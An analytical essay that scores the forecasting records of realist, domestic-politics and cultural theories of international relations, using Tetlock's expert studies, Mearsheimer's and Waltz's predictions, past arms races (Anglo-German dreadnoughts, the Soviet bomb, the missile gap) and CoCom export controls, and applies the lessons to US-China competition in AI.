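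Tetlock also placed the experts on a scale from realist to idealist. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that moderates forecast better than people at either end, as they did on scales from left to right and from optimist to pessimist. How the experts thought mattered more than what they believed. Those Tetlock called foxes, who combined many smaller ideas and doubted them all, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. Extreme views made hedgehogs much less accurate but foxes slightly more accurate, so a committed realist could still forecast well by staying open to other explanations.

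Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them, by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If a failed forecast should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have ended up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%.

Open-mindedness led to errors too. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked them to judge many detailed scenarios separately. The scenario probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 158% overall and 209% among foxes, the more open-minded experts. Anyone who combines several theories of US–China rivalry could easily make the same mistake.

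The hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs' extreme errors partly canceled out. *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, also describes group forecasts as particularly accurate. Averaging the forecasts of several realists and their critics may be wiser than choosing the most persuasive of them.

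### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock's project included a smaller exercise with much longer deadlines. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about secession and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

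Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). A no-change forecast would have scored 0.08, and a base-rate forecast 0.07, even with the true rates known in advance. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and non-specialists 45%.

Specialists did no better than other forecasters at predicting border changes. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, where lower is better, though both beat the 0.15 scored by a forecast of no change. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on the study, thinks expertise helps most where causes are fairly regular but not obvious. Building a bomb takes known steps, whereas borders change for many different local reasons.

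The samples were small. Only four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 group were proliferation specialists, and nine were border specialists. Only three countries on the lists (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to easy questions in a calm period.

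Members of the 1997 group who expected power politics to go on dominating the world also saw less risk that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat over the next 10, 25, 50 or 100 years. The correlations were moderate, between -0.37 and -0.47, and surprised the researchers, but they fit Waltz's view that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. Nobody used one in combat before 2022, so low estimates scored well. However, Tetlock and colleagues list confidence in deterrence and knowledge of proliferation, but not belief in power politics, among the things the more accurate forecasters on this question had in common. A single nuclear attack before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving proliferation specialists a score of 0.85 and the others 0.73.

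### Were the worse forecasters thinking like realists?

Etel Solingen, another commentator, suggested that the non-specialists did worse because they reasoned like structural realists. Structural realists expect a state with nuclear-armed enemies and the means to build a bomb to build one eventually, because it can't rely on anyone else for protection. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, checked Solingen's suggestion against the average 25-year forecasts.

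| | Specialists | Others | Declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |
| Egypt | 4% | 8% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Germany | 6% | 5% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| 12 others | 4% | 8% | No |

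They concluded that the better forecasters were more likely to be "eclectic foxes than neo-realist hedgehogs". The table supports this only in part. The non-specialists gave higher probabilities than the specialists did to most of the eight countries that would have worried a realist but never declared a bomb. But a realist should also have been confident about India and Pakistan, which are hostile neighbors, and the non-specialists were less confident about them than the specialists were. The non-specialists also gave twice the specialists' probability to the remaining group, which included Sweden and Brazil. People who know little about a subject often stay closer to the middle of the scale, and that would explain most of the pattern without any theory of world politics.

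In 1997, one specialist made an eclectic forecast that combined outside pressure with popular feeling. The specialist thought many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. South Asia and North Korea were the exceptions, because "international sanctions are no match for nationalist passions in those regions". In the Middle East, the specialist expected Israel and the United States to make building a bomb difficult. The forecast correctly identified all three new nuclear powers.

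### Mearsheimer on Europe and Ukraine

In August 1990, John Mearsheimer wrote in *The Atlantic* that "the prospect of major crises, even wars, in Europe is likely to increase dramatically". He expected the next 45 years to be substantially more violent than the previous 45. Taken literally, his forecast was right. The wars in the former Yugoslavia killed more than 100,000 people, and the war in Ukraine has killed far more.

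His reasons hold up less well. Mearsheimer expected the danger to come from renewed competition among several great powers once the Americans and Soviets had left, but France, Germany and Britain have not come close to fighting one another. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, defends him by pointing to the first footnote of the longer academic version, which assumed that NATO would dissolve. Since NATO expanded instead, Poast calls the forecast "actually quite accurate". But if the forecast applied only to a Europe without NATO, it is better described as untested, since neither the peace among the western powers nor the wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine can count as evidence for or against it.

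Mearsheimer's 1993 article on Ukraine in *Foreign Affairs* is easier to judge. Ukraine had inherited a large nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union, and Mearsheimer wrote that "it is unlikely that Ukraine will transfer its remaining nuclear weapons to Russia". Ukraine agreed to do so in January 1994, and the last warheads left in 1996. One critic later claimed that Mearsheimer had said in 1992 that it would be "a tremendous blow to realist theory" if Ukraine gave up its weapons.

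The same article called Ukrainian nuclear weapons the only reliable deterrent to Russian aggression. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer therefore predicted the danger to Ukraine better than he predicted its government's response. It was already known in 1993 that Ukraine was nearly bankrupt, did not control the launch codes and was under pressure from both Washington and Moscow. A realist can argue that this left Ukraine little choice but to give up the weapons, but Mearsheimer expected it to keep them despite these constraints.

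### Waltz on Japan, Germany and NATO

Waltz predicted in *International Security* in 1993 that Japan, China, and Germany or a West European state might become great powers in "ten to twenty years". Only China clearly has. He also expected Japan and Germany to want nuclear weapons, but he gave no deadline, asking instead how long they could live beside nuclear states "while denying themselves similar capabilities". Tetlock's proliferation specialists, who put the 25-year chances at 5% and 6%, were much closer.

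Waltz was blunter about the Western alliance, writing, "NATO's days are not numbered, but its years are." NATO then had 16 members and now has 32. In 2000 he maintained that events had borne out his expectation "in a basic sense", because an alliance with no clear enemy no longer guaranteed its members against anyone. LeCompte lists seven defenses that Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed, including that the test was flawed and that the forecast was right but the timing wrong. Waltz was in effect disputing the test. His defense became harder to sustain after 2022, as NATO's members again had an obvious enemy and two more countries joined.

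### Cultural forecasts about Japan and the Soviet Union

In the same journal and year, Thomas Berger made a nearly opposite forecast about Japan. He argued that the Second World War had left the Japanese deeply distrustful of their own armed forces, so Japan was unlikely to become a major military power in the foreseeable future. He was right for the next two decades. Anyone who simply predicted no change would also have been right, but Waltz had expected change, so this comparison favors the cultural account.

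A cultural reading of the Soviet Union did worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet strategy. The panel's leader, Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia, thought Soviet leaders had learned from Russian history and Marxism to seek victory in a nuclear war rather than a stable balance. The panel forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. Poor information about Soviet factories may explain part of the error, but the panel's view of Soviet intentions made a high number look plausible.

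### Scoring the forecasts

None of these scholars gave a probability, so the percentages below are guesses based on their wording. The dates are also partly guesses. The table adds Mearsheimer's claim in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that China and the United States "are destined to be adversaries as China's power grows".

| Forecast | Read as | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
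| Mearsheimer, 1990: Europe more violent in the next 45 years than in the last 45 | 75% | Yes, already | 0.06 |
| Mearsheimer, 1993: Ukraine keeps its nuclear weapons | 80% | No | 0.64 |
| Mearsheimer, 2001: China and the US become adversaries | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |
| Waltz, 1993: NATO gone by 2013 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Waltz, 1993: Japan nuclear-armed by 2018 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Waltz, 1993: Germany nuclear-armed by 2018 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
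| Berger, 1993: Japan not a major military power by 2013 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The six realist forecasts average 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Without Ukraine, the average improves to 0.21. Six forecasts are too few to judge a school by, especially when people remember them because they were bold. Both men's errors concerned what particular governments would do with weapons and alliances, whereas Mearsheimer was right about the general direction of US-China relations.

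### What a theorist's record can show

In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), Tetlock argues that a record like this reveals little about whether realism is true. A theory describes what happens when other things are equal, which they almost never are in world politics. Mearsheimer may have gone wrong on Ukraine because realism is false, because he misjudged Ukraine's finances, or because American diplomats were unusually persistent. But theorists who advise governments also ask people to trust their predictions about what a policy will lead to, and Tetlock thinks their records help show how far to trust those predictions.

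Poast similarly thinks readers can reject Mearsheimer's commentary on the war in Ukraine and still find realism useful. Karkour (2026) points out in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory* that scholars have rarely examined how Mearsheimer's commentary relates to his theory.

Tetlock's distinction is sound when applied to one adviser but weaker when applied to many. If twenty realists with different knowledge and temperaments all overestimated how many states would build nuclear weapons, personal misjudgment would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could look for such shared errors by recording each forecaster's theory before the forecasting begins.

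### The bargaining model's 90%

Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model has the best-known record of any forecasting method based on domestic politics. Long Now's *Predictions & Prescriptions* repeats the usual claim that a CIA analysis found the model 90% accurate. The claim goes back to Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who reported in 1995 on the agency's use of the model.

According to Bueno de Mesquita, Feder found that the model and the country experts who supplied its inputs both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time. But the model predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. Kesten Green concluded in 2002 that the two had done equally well, and Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored this difference in precision. Outsiders could not settle the matter because, as of 2010, the CIA had released a list of the questions but not the years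 in which it asked them.

Tetlock called the model's record impressive but objected that a high hit rate means little if the questions are easy, like whether it will rain in Phoenix, or if the forecaster raises many false alarms. He added that the average of several experts' opinions usually beats a single expert, so the model may have done no more than average opinions.

Christopher Achen found that for 162 European Union decisions, an average of the governments' starting positions, weighted by influence and salience, predicted outcomes about as well as any of the more elaborate models. Bueno de Mesquita then tested the 2009 version of his model on the same decisions. On a 100-point scale, its average error was 22.8 points, against 22.5 for the weighted average. On nine decisions for which he also had estimates of each government's flexibility, the model's error was 8.9 points and the weighted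 average's was 11.8. He considers the nine a fairer test, because the model needs those estimates and most of the other decisions involved more cooperation than it assumes. He may be right, but nine decisions are not many. Until the model has been tested on more of them, the weighted average is a sensible choice for forecasting chip policy.

Some of his published forecasts were both difficult and correct. In 1984 he forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, and five years later they did. In a book published shortly before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, he predicted that the summit would fail.

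He also used data from 1980 to project how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year until 2008. In the 1980s, the model's average error was 16 points, compared with 8 for a no-change forecast. From 2001 to 2008, the model did better, with an error of 19 points compared with 29. But he made these projections around 2010, when the outcomes were already known, using a theory of when regimes change that he had helped publish in 2009.

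### The end of the Cold War

In 1992 John Lewis Gaddis argued that none of the main approaches to international politics had foreseen how the Cold War would end, and that this cast doubt on all of them. In *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*, Singer admitted that many of his colleagues might prefer to change the subject.

Waltz wrote in 1979 that the superpower club "will long remain the world's most exclusive one". He meant that it was hard to join, and did not expect a member to drop out. Kennan came closer in 1947, when he wrote that if anything disrupted the Communist Party's unity, Soviet Russia "might be changed overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest" societies. *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* (1970), by the dissident Andrei Amalrik, predicted that the country would break up along national lines in the early 1980s after a war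 with China. It did break up, but in 1991 and without the war.

In a 1996 reply to the critics in the *British Journal of Political Science*, James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett argued that scientific predictions, unlike prophecies, are conditional. They cited Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts as evidence that political science can predict. They also drew on research showing that democracies rarely fight one another, which implied that tensions would fall if the Soviet Union became more democratic. Some scholars had noticed this implication before the Cold War ended.

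This is a good answer to the charge that the whole field failed, but it leaves out the hardest part of the forecast, which was whether Mikhail Gorbachev or anyone else would open up the Soviet system. Suppose a forecaster in 1985 thought major democratic reform within five years was 20% likely, and that the Cold War had an 80% chance of ending with reform and a 5% chance without it. The overall chance of the Cold War ending was then (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.05), or 20%. If the forecaster had thought reform only 2% likely, the same theory would have given 6.5%.

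Realists, most famously William Wohlforth in the 1990s, have since argued that the Soviet Union retreated because it was in decline and could no longer afford the rivalry. But a declining power can also fight before it gets any weaker, as power transition theorists have long warned, and few realists said in 1985 which course Moscow would choose. If a realist had given the peaceful end a 5% chance and a domestic-politics theorist had given it 20%, the outcome would have multiplied the odds in favor of the domestic-politics theory over the realist one by four.

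## Past races to build: battleships, the atomic bomb and missiles

Governments leave dated records of the ships and missiles they order, so past arms races allow a fuller test of the theories than a few scholars' predictions do. The forecasts below are still made in hindsight, because nobody in 1898 wrote down what a structural realist expected, so each uses only facts that people could have known at the start. Whether two rivals will race is also a different question from how fast, how much and when they will build. Jervis's warning about the choice of cases applies too, since the rivals did race in all three. These cases leave out, for example, the large battle fleet that the United States built around 1900, which Britain did not try to outbuild.

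### The Anglo-German naval race

In 1898 Britain had by far the world's largest navy and depended on imported food. Germany had a powerful army, a fast-growing economy and two hostile neighbors, France and Russia, which had been allies since 1894. A structural realist would have confidently predicted that Britain would outbuild any fleet able to threaten its home waters. Germany's choice was harder to predict. An offensive realist might have expected a rising power to want a great navy, while a defensive realist would have expected Germany to put its army first, since Britain was sure to respond to a German naval buildup.

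Domestic politics gave a clearer reason to expect a German fleet. *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War* (Solingen, 2014) describes the "iron and rye" coalition that dominated German politics. Heavy industry wanted orders for ships, and Prussian landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain. Each group supported the other's demand, and the tariffs helped pay for the ships. A forecaster who knew about this bargain would have expected Germany to keep building, whatever Britain did, until the partners quarreled over the cost.

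In *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, the British diplomat Eyre Crowe (1907) combined a realist forecast with a cultural one. He wrote that Britain's opposition to any state seeking to dominate the others "assumes almost the form of a law of nature". He also traced Germany's demand for colonies to a Prussian habit of deliberate expansion that went back to Frederick the Great. But Prussia had expanded on land with its army, so anyone relying on Prussian habits alone in 1898 would probably not have forecast a battle fleet.

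Germany's navy laws set out its plans years ahead. The 1898 law provided for 19 battleships and the 1900 law for 38. By 1908 the planned total was 58 capital ships, the largest warships of the day. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the program, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which he thought would have an even chance in battle and would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. His plan depended on the forecast, set out in the Imperial Naval Office's draft memorandum *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), that Britain could not expand its navy as fast as Germany because it had so many old ships to replace and trouble finding crews.

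At first Britain seemed to prove Tirpitz right. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every earlier battleship obsolete and so wiped out much of Britain's lead. The Liberals had just won an election in which many of them promised to spend less on arms. The table counts the dreadnoughts and battlecruisers that Lawrence Sondhaus lists for each year's program in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. The British total for 1909-10 includes two ships that Australia and New Zealand paid for.

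| Budget year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905-06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906-07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907-08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908-09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909-10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1910-11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911-12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912-13 | 5 | 2 |
| 1913-14 | 5 | 3 |

The jump in 1909 followed a public scare. British ministers suspected that German shipyards were secretly starting work early. Prime Minister Herbert Asquith assumed that Germany would have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912, and the opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, said 21. Germany had completed nine by then. Tirpitz correctly told a Reichstag committee that there would be 13 by late 1912, but few people in Britain believed him.

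The structural realist forecast was most accurate about the direction of Britain's program and the final balance. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, Britain entered the war with 45 of these ships in service or under construction and Germany with 26. The forecast did badly on timing, because Britain was cutting its program while Germany was enlarging its own. A domestic-politics forecaster would have predicted the Liberal cuts but not that a Liberal government would order eight ships in 1909. Part of the explanation for that order is that illness had forced the previous prime minister to resign in April 1908, and his successor, Asquith, came from the party's pro-navy wing. The cuts were also less reckless than they look, because Britain still expected to have ten of the new ships by 1910 to Germany's five.

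Germany's 1908 naval law was the best guide to how fast it would build. The law called for four ships a year for four years and then two a year, and Germany ordered exactly that from 1908 to 1912. British ministers overestimated the pace because they focused on how many ships German yards could build with unlimited money and paid too little attention to what the Reichstag had voted to fund.

### Why Germany slowed down

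The 1908 law already scheduled the drop to two ships in 1912, but Tirpitz had always intended to fill the gap with another law, and only partly succeeded. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, dates Germany's decision to put the army ahead of dreadnoughts to the winter of 1911-12. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan and in 1910 had reorganized its army to mobilize faster. A crisis with France over Morocco had also just ended in disappointment for Germany, which suggested that the fleet was little use for pressuring other governments.

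These were outside pressures, as a realist would expect, but Germany responded to them late. In May 1909 Tirpitz had all but admitted in private that the race was lost, and proposed to "stick it out". With the Kaiser's backing, he blocked every compromise Britain might have accepted. Conservatives in the Reichstag defeated an inheritance tax that would have helped pay for the ships. The coalition therefore helps explain why Germany kept building and why it couldn't afford to build faster.

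The idea of the fleet came before the coalition, however. According to *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, Tirpitz argued on military grounds for concentrating a battle fleet in the North Sea in an 1896 letter, before the government revived the alliance of industrialists and landowners. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser 2004) distinguishes build-ups that suit a state's security environment from those that make the state less safe. Britain's build-up suited its environment, while Germany's probably made it less safe. If so, a forecaster who assumed that states respond sensibly to their surroundings would have been right about Britain and wrong about Germany for more than a decade.

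Britain and Germany also came close to a deal on the number of ships. By the end of 1909 Tirpitz would accept 15 British ships for every 10 German ones, and the Admiralty wanted 16. But Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, which would have undermined Britain's understandings with France and Russia. A forecaster who followed only the ship ratios would have greatly overestimated the chance of a deal.

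### The atomic bomb

In August 1945 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was its only plausible military rival. All three families of theory would have predicted that Stalin would build a bomb. Realists would have pointed to the imbalance of power. A domestic-politics theorist could have said that Stalin needed the support of so few people that he could fund the project while his country went hungry. A cultural theorist would have cited the old Russian insecurity that Kennan described. On August 20, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash program.

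The date of the first Soviet bomb was much harder to predict. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years, partly because he believed they had too little good uranium. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that a rival could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant came closest by reasoning from physics and engineering. A theory of state behavior could have helped them predict that Moscow would try hard, but not when it would succeed.

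Spies inside the American atomic bomb project also saved Soviet scientists time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reports philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that even wartime levels of secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader.

The United States built atomic bombs more slowly than a realist might have expected of a state with a temporary monopoly, and it had only about a dozen in 1947. Voters wanted the troops home and taxes lowered, and Congress cut military spending sharply, though shortages of material and skilled staff also slowed production. The domestic-politics forecast was probably closer than the realist one.

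### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. Under the plan, written by advisers led by David Lilienthal, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom senators trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch added a provision that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working.

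Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and the great powers would keep their vetoes. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never carried out because it needed Soviet agreement.

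Relative gains explain this deadlock well. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their territory to inspectors and stopped their own project while the Americans still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, only American scientists would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without a reliable way to check what the Soviets were doing. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that Moscow saw the American plan as an attempt to make US dominance permanent. Another gives several causes, including excessive secrecy, domestic political maneuvering and concerns about sovereignty.

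Baruch's additions to the American plan probably ruled out very few deals that both sides would have accepted. The case for domestic politics is that Truman picked Baruch to win over the Senate, and Baruch's clause on the veto then gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. In August 1946 Congress also restricted the sharing of atomic secrets by law, even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set was small. But Stalin had ordered his own bomb ten months before Baruch spoke, and his scientists started their first reactor on December 25, 1946, a few days before the vote. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. A government that hoped for a deal might still have kept working in case the talks failed, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

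According to the study that emphasizes American dominance, the superpowers could agree on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other. This implies that an AI deal restraining both countries becomes more likely as the gap between them closes, and that a proposal by the leader to freeze its lead will fail.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket in October to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States had many more bombers that could reach its rival. A structural realist would therefore have expected Moscow to build ICBMs as fast as it could and Washington to respond. A domestic-politics theorist would have expected the American armed services to produce estimates that suited their budgets, and the Democrats, who did not hold the White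 House, to use the issue. Gray's account of American culture would have suggested a technological answer to Sputnik, but not its size.

American intelligence estimates of how many ICBMs the Soviets would have in mid-1961 fell as that date approached.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies jointly, August 1958 | up to 500 (by 1961 or 1962) |
| Air Force, August 1960 | about 200 |
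| CIA, August 1960 | about 150 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | about 50 |
| Intelligence agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number ready for use | about 4 |

The 1960 figures fit the idea that officials' views follow the interests of their own organizations. The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, gave the highest estimate, and the two services that competed with it for money gave the lowest. But even the Army and Navy estimates were more than ten times too high. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and analysts filled in the rest by asking how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. British ministers had made the same mistake in 1909. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in public that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he deployed only a handful of the first Soviet ICBMs because they were huge and took many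 hours to prepare for launch, and he was waiting for a better model.

Realists could fairly say they were right in the long run, since the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs by about 1970. But a forecaster who had relied on realism to predict the number of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 would have been badly wrong.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed but did not want to reveal what the spy planes had found. In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By September, satellite photographs had largely confirmed that McNamara was right.

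The American build-up went on anyway. Kennedy had sped up the Polaris missile submarine program and expanded the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. If Washington had been reacting only to the number of Soviet missiles, it should have cut these plans sharply when the estimate fell from hundreds to a couple of dozen.

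Both offensive realists and domestic-politics theorists can explain why the American missile build-up continued. Offensive realists would say that Washington was keeping the superiority it already had. McNamara gave a more defensive reason in 1967, saying that the United States had built more than it needed because it had been unsure how many missiles the Soviets would deploy. The size of the force is easier to explain by domestic politics. Air Force commanders wanted several times as many Minuteman missiles as the 1,000 they got. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in Kennedy's White House, recalled that some of the staff thought even the smaller program excessive. In his account, McNamara was already fighting the Air Force over a new bomber and could not easily refuse it missiles too. Realists would have been right to expect the build-up to continue, but they could not have derived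 the figure of 1,000 from the size of the Soviet force.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, though they see possible arms races in particular military applications. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.

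Because private companies lead American AI development, its pace is harder to predict from government decisions. Governments paid for every battleship and missile, so a forecaster could learn a lot from a navy law or a defense budget. American AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, and Congress does not set how many data centers they build. Forecasting the American pace therefore means forecasting company investment, which the three families of theory barely cover. The theories are more useful for decisions that governments still make, such as whether to license a chip for export.

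The ruling coalitions may differ too. Solingen compared Germany in 1914 with China in 2014 and found that Chinese leaders, unlike the Kaiser's coalition, had tied their political survival to foreign trade and investment, which gave them a strong reason to avoid war. The comparison is now dated, and chip controls may have weakened that reason by helping the Chinese firms that gain from self-reliance. Forecasters who use theories of domestic politics should check how much influence those firms have gained before assuming that trade will still restrain Beijing.

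Being ahead in AI is also harder to define. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Kot draws on, argues that spreading a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it. His evidence, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), comes from earlier industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never caught up. The benefits of such technologies come slowly because firms have to reorganize around them. Ding thinks this depends more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* quotes a similar view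 from Michael Horowitz, that a technology's impact often depends at least as much on how societies adopt it as on the technology itself.

If Ding is right, a lead of a few months in the best model matters less than people think, and a government that cared only about power would put more effort into training engineers and helping firms adopt AI. But Ding's theory explains what makes countries powerful, and officials may not believe it. British politicians panicked in 1909 over a projected count of dreadnoughts, and Americans in 1957 over a satellite. Governments may react in the same way to an impressive Chinese model while ignoring statistics on how many Chinese factories use AI. The arms-race cases would then predict government decisions well even though they describe the technology poorly. Forecasters can test this by recording whether new American measures tend to follow Chinese model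 releases or new figures on adoption.

Ding's argument is also based on technologies that spread over decades and could not carry out research themselves. American factories took about 40 years to switch to electric power. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a lead of a few months could grow before the slower country benefits from wider adoption.

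## Past attempts to deny a rival technology

A government that fears losing its lead can build faster or try to slow its rival down. Denying a rival a technology is hard to do alone, because allies may keep selling it and the rival may copy what it can't buy. Structural realists therefore expect a state to withhold only what its rival can't get elsewhere. The precedents below test that prediction against those of the other theories, again in hindsight.

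### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

In November 1949 the United States and several allies agreed to coordinate their controls on exports to communist countries. Their committee, known as CoCom, had 15 members by 1953, including Japan. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, members kept one list for arms, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers, and argued mostly about the industrial list. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception, which any member government could veto.

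A structural realist would have expected CoCom's list of embargoed goods to grow when the Soviet threat grew and shrink when it receded. A domestic-politics theorist would have expected it to shrink as Western exporters found customers in the East. A cultural theorist would have expected Americans, with their faith in technological superiority, to want a longer list than Europeans did. CoCom kept the list secret, but researchers estimated its length from national lists and interviews.

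| Date | Embargoed items |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The list more than tripled during the Korean War and shrank soon after, as a realist would have predicted. But American influence over the allies was also falling. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

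In the 1970s the list stayed about the same length, but members made more exceptions to it. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Members turned down only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered in 1977, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States made 419 of the requests. It was stricter about other countries' sales than about its own, which fits the domestic-politics forecast better than the cultural one. Realists have difficulty explaining why West Germany, which faced the Soviet army directly, wanted looser rules than Washington did. Realists could answer that American troops made West Germany safe enough to trade.

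Structural realism best predicted the major changes in export controls. Washington pressed for tighter controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. CoCom's members began to rethink the controls in 1990, as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, and closed the committee in 1994. Between these changes, domestic politics better predicted what companies could sell.

Moscow responded by buying, stealing and copying Western technology. Soviet engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers from the late 1960s, and OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) concluded that the Soviet military had undoubtedly gained from Western technology. Waltz's claim that states imitate what works would have predicted this effort, but not that Soviet computers would remain years behind.

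### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known breach began in April 1981. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with four milling machines that could shape propellers 30 feet across, for $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the computers that controlled them. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter. CoCom banned the export of machines that could move along three or more axes independently, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that these had only two, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Toshiba Machine later sold four smaller machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for $10.7 million. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy varied widely, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

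The argument in Washington was a good example of bureaucratic politics. In *The Toshiba Case* (Studies in Intelligence, 1990), a CIA officer recalls how other departments used the agency's findings. Defense officials leaked them to argue for more submarine funding. State Department officials used them to press Japan for tighter controls, and at first asked the CIA to bypass State's own intelligence bureau to save time. Once the findings began to hurt State's case, the same officials insisted that all the intelligence agencies agree on each report, knowing this would delay the reports.

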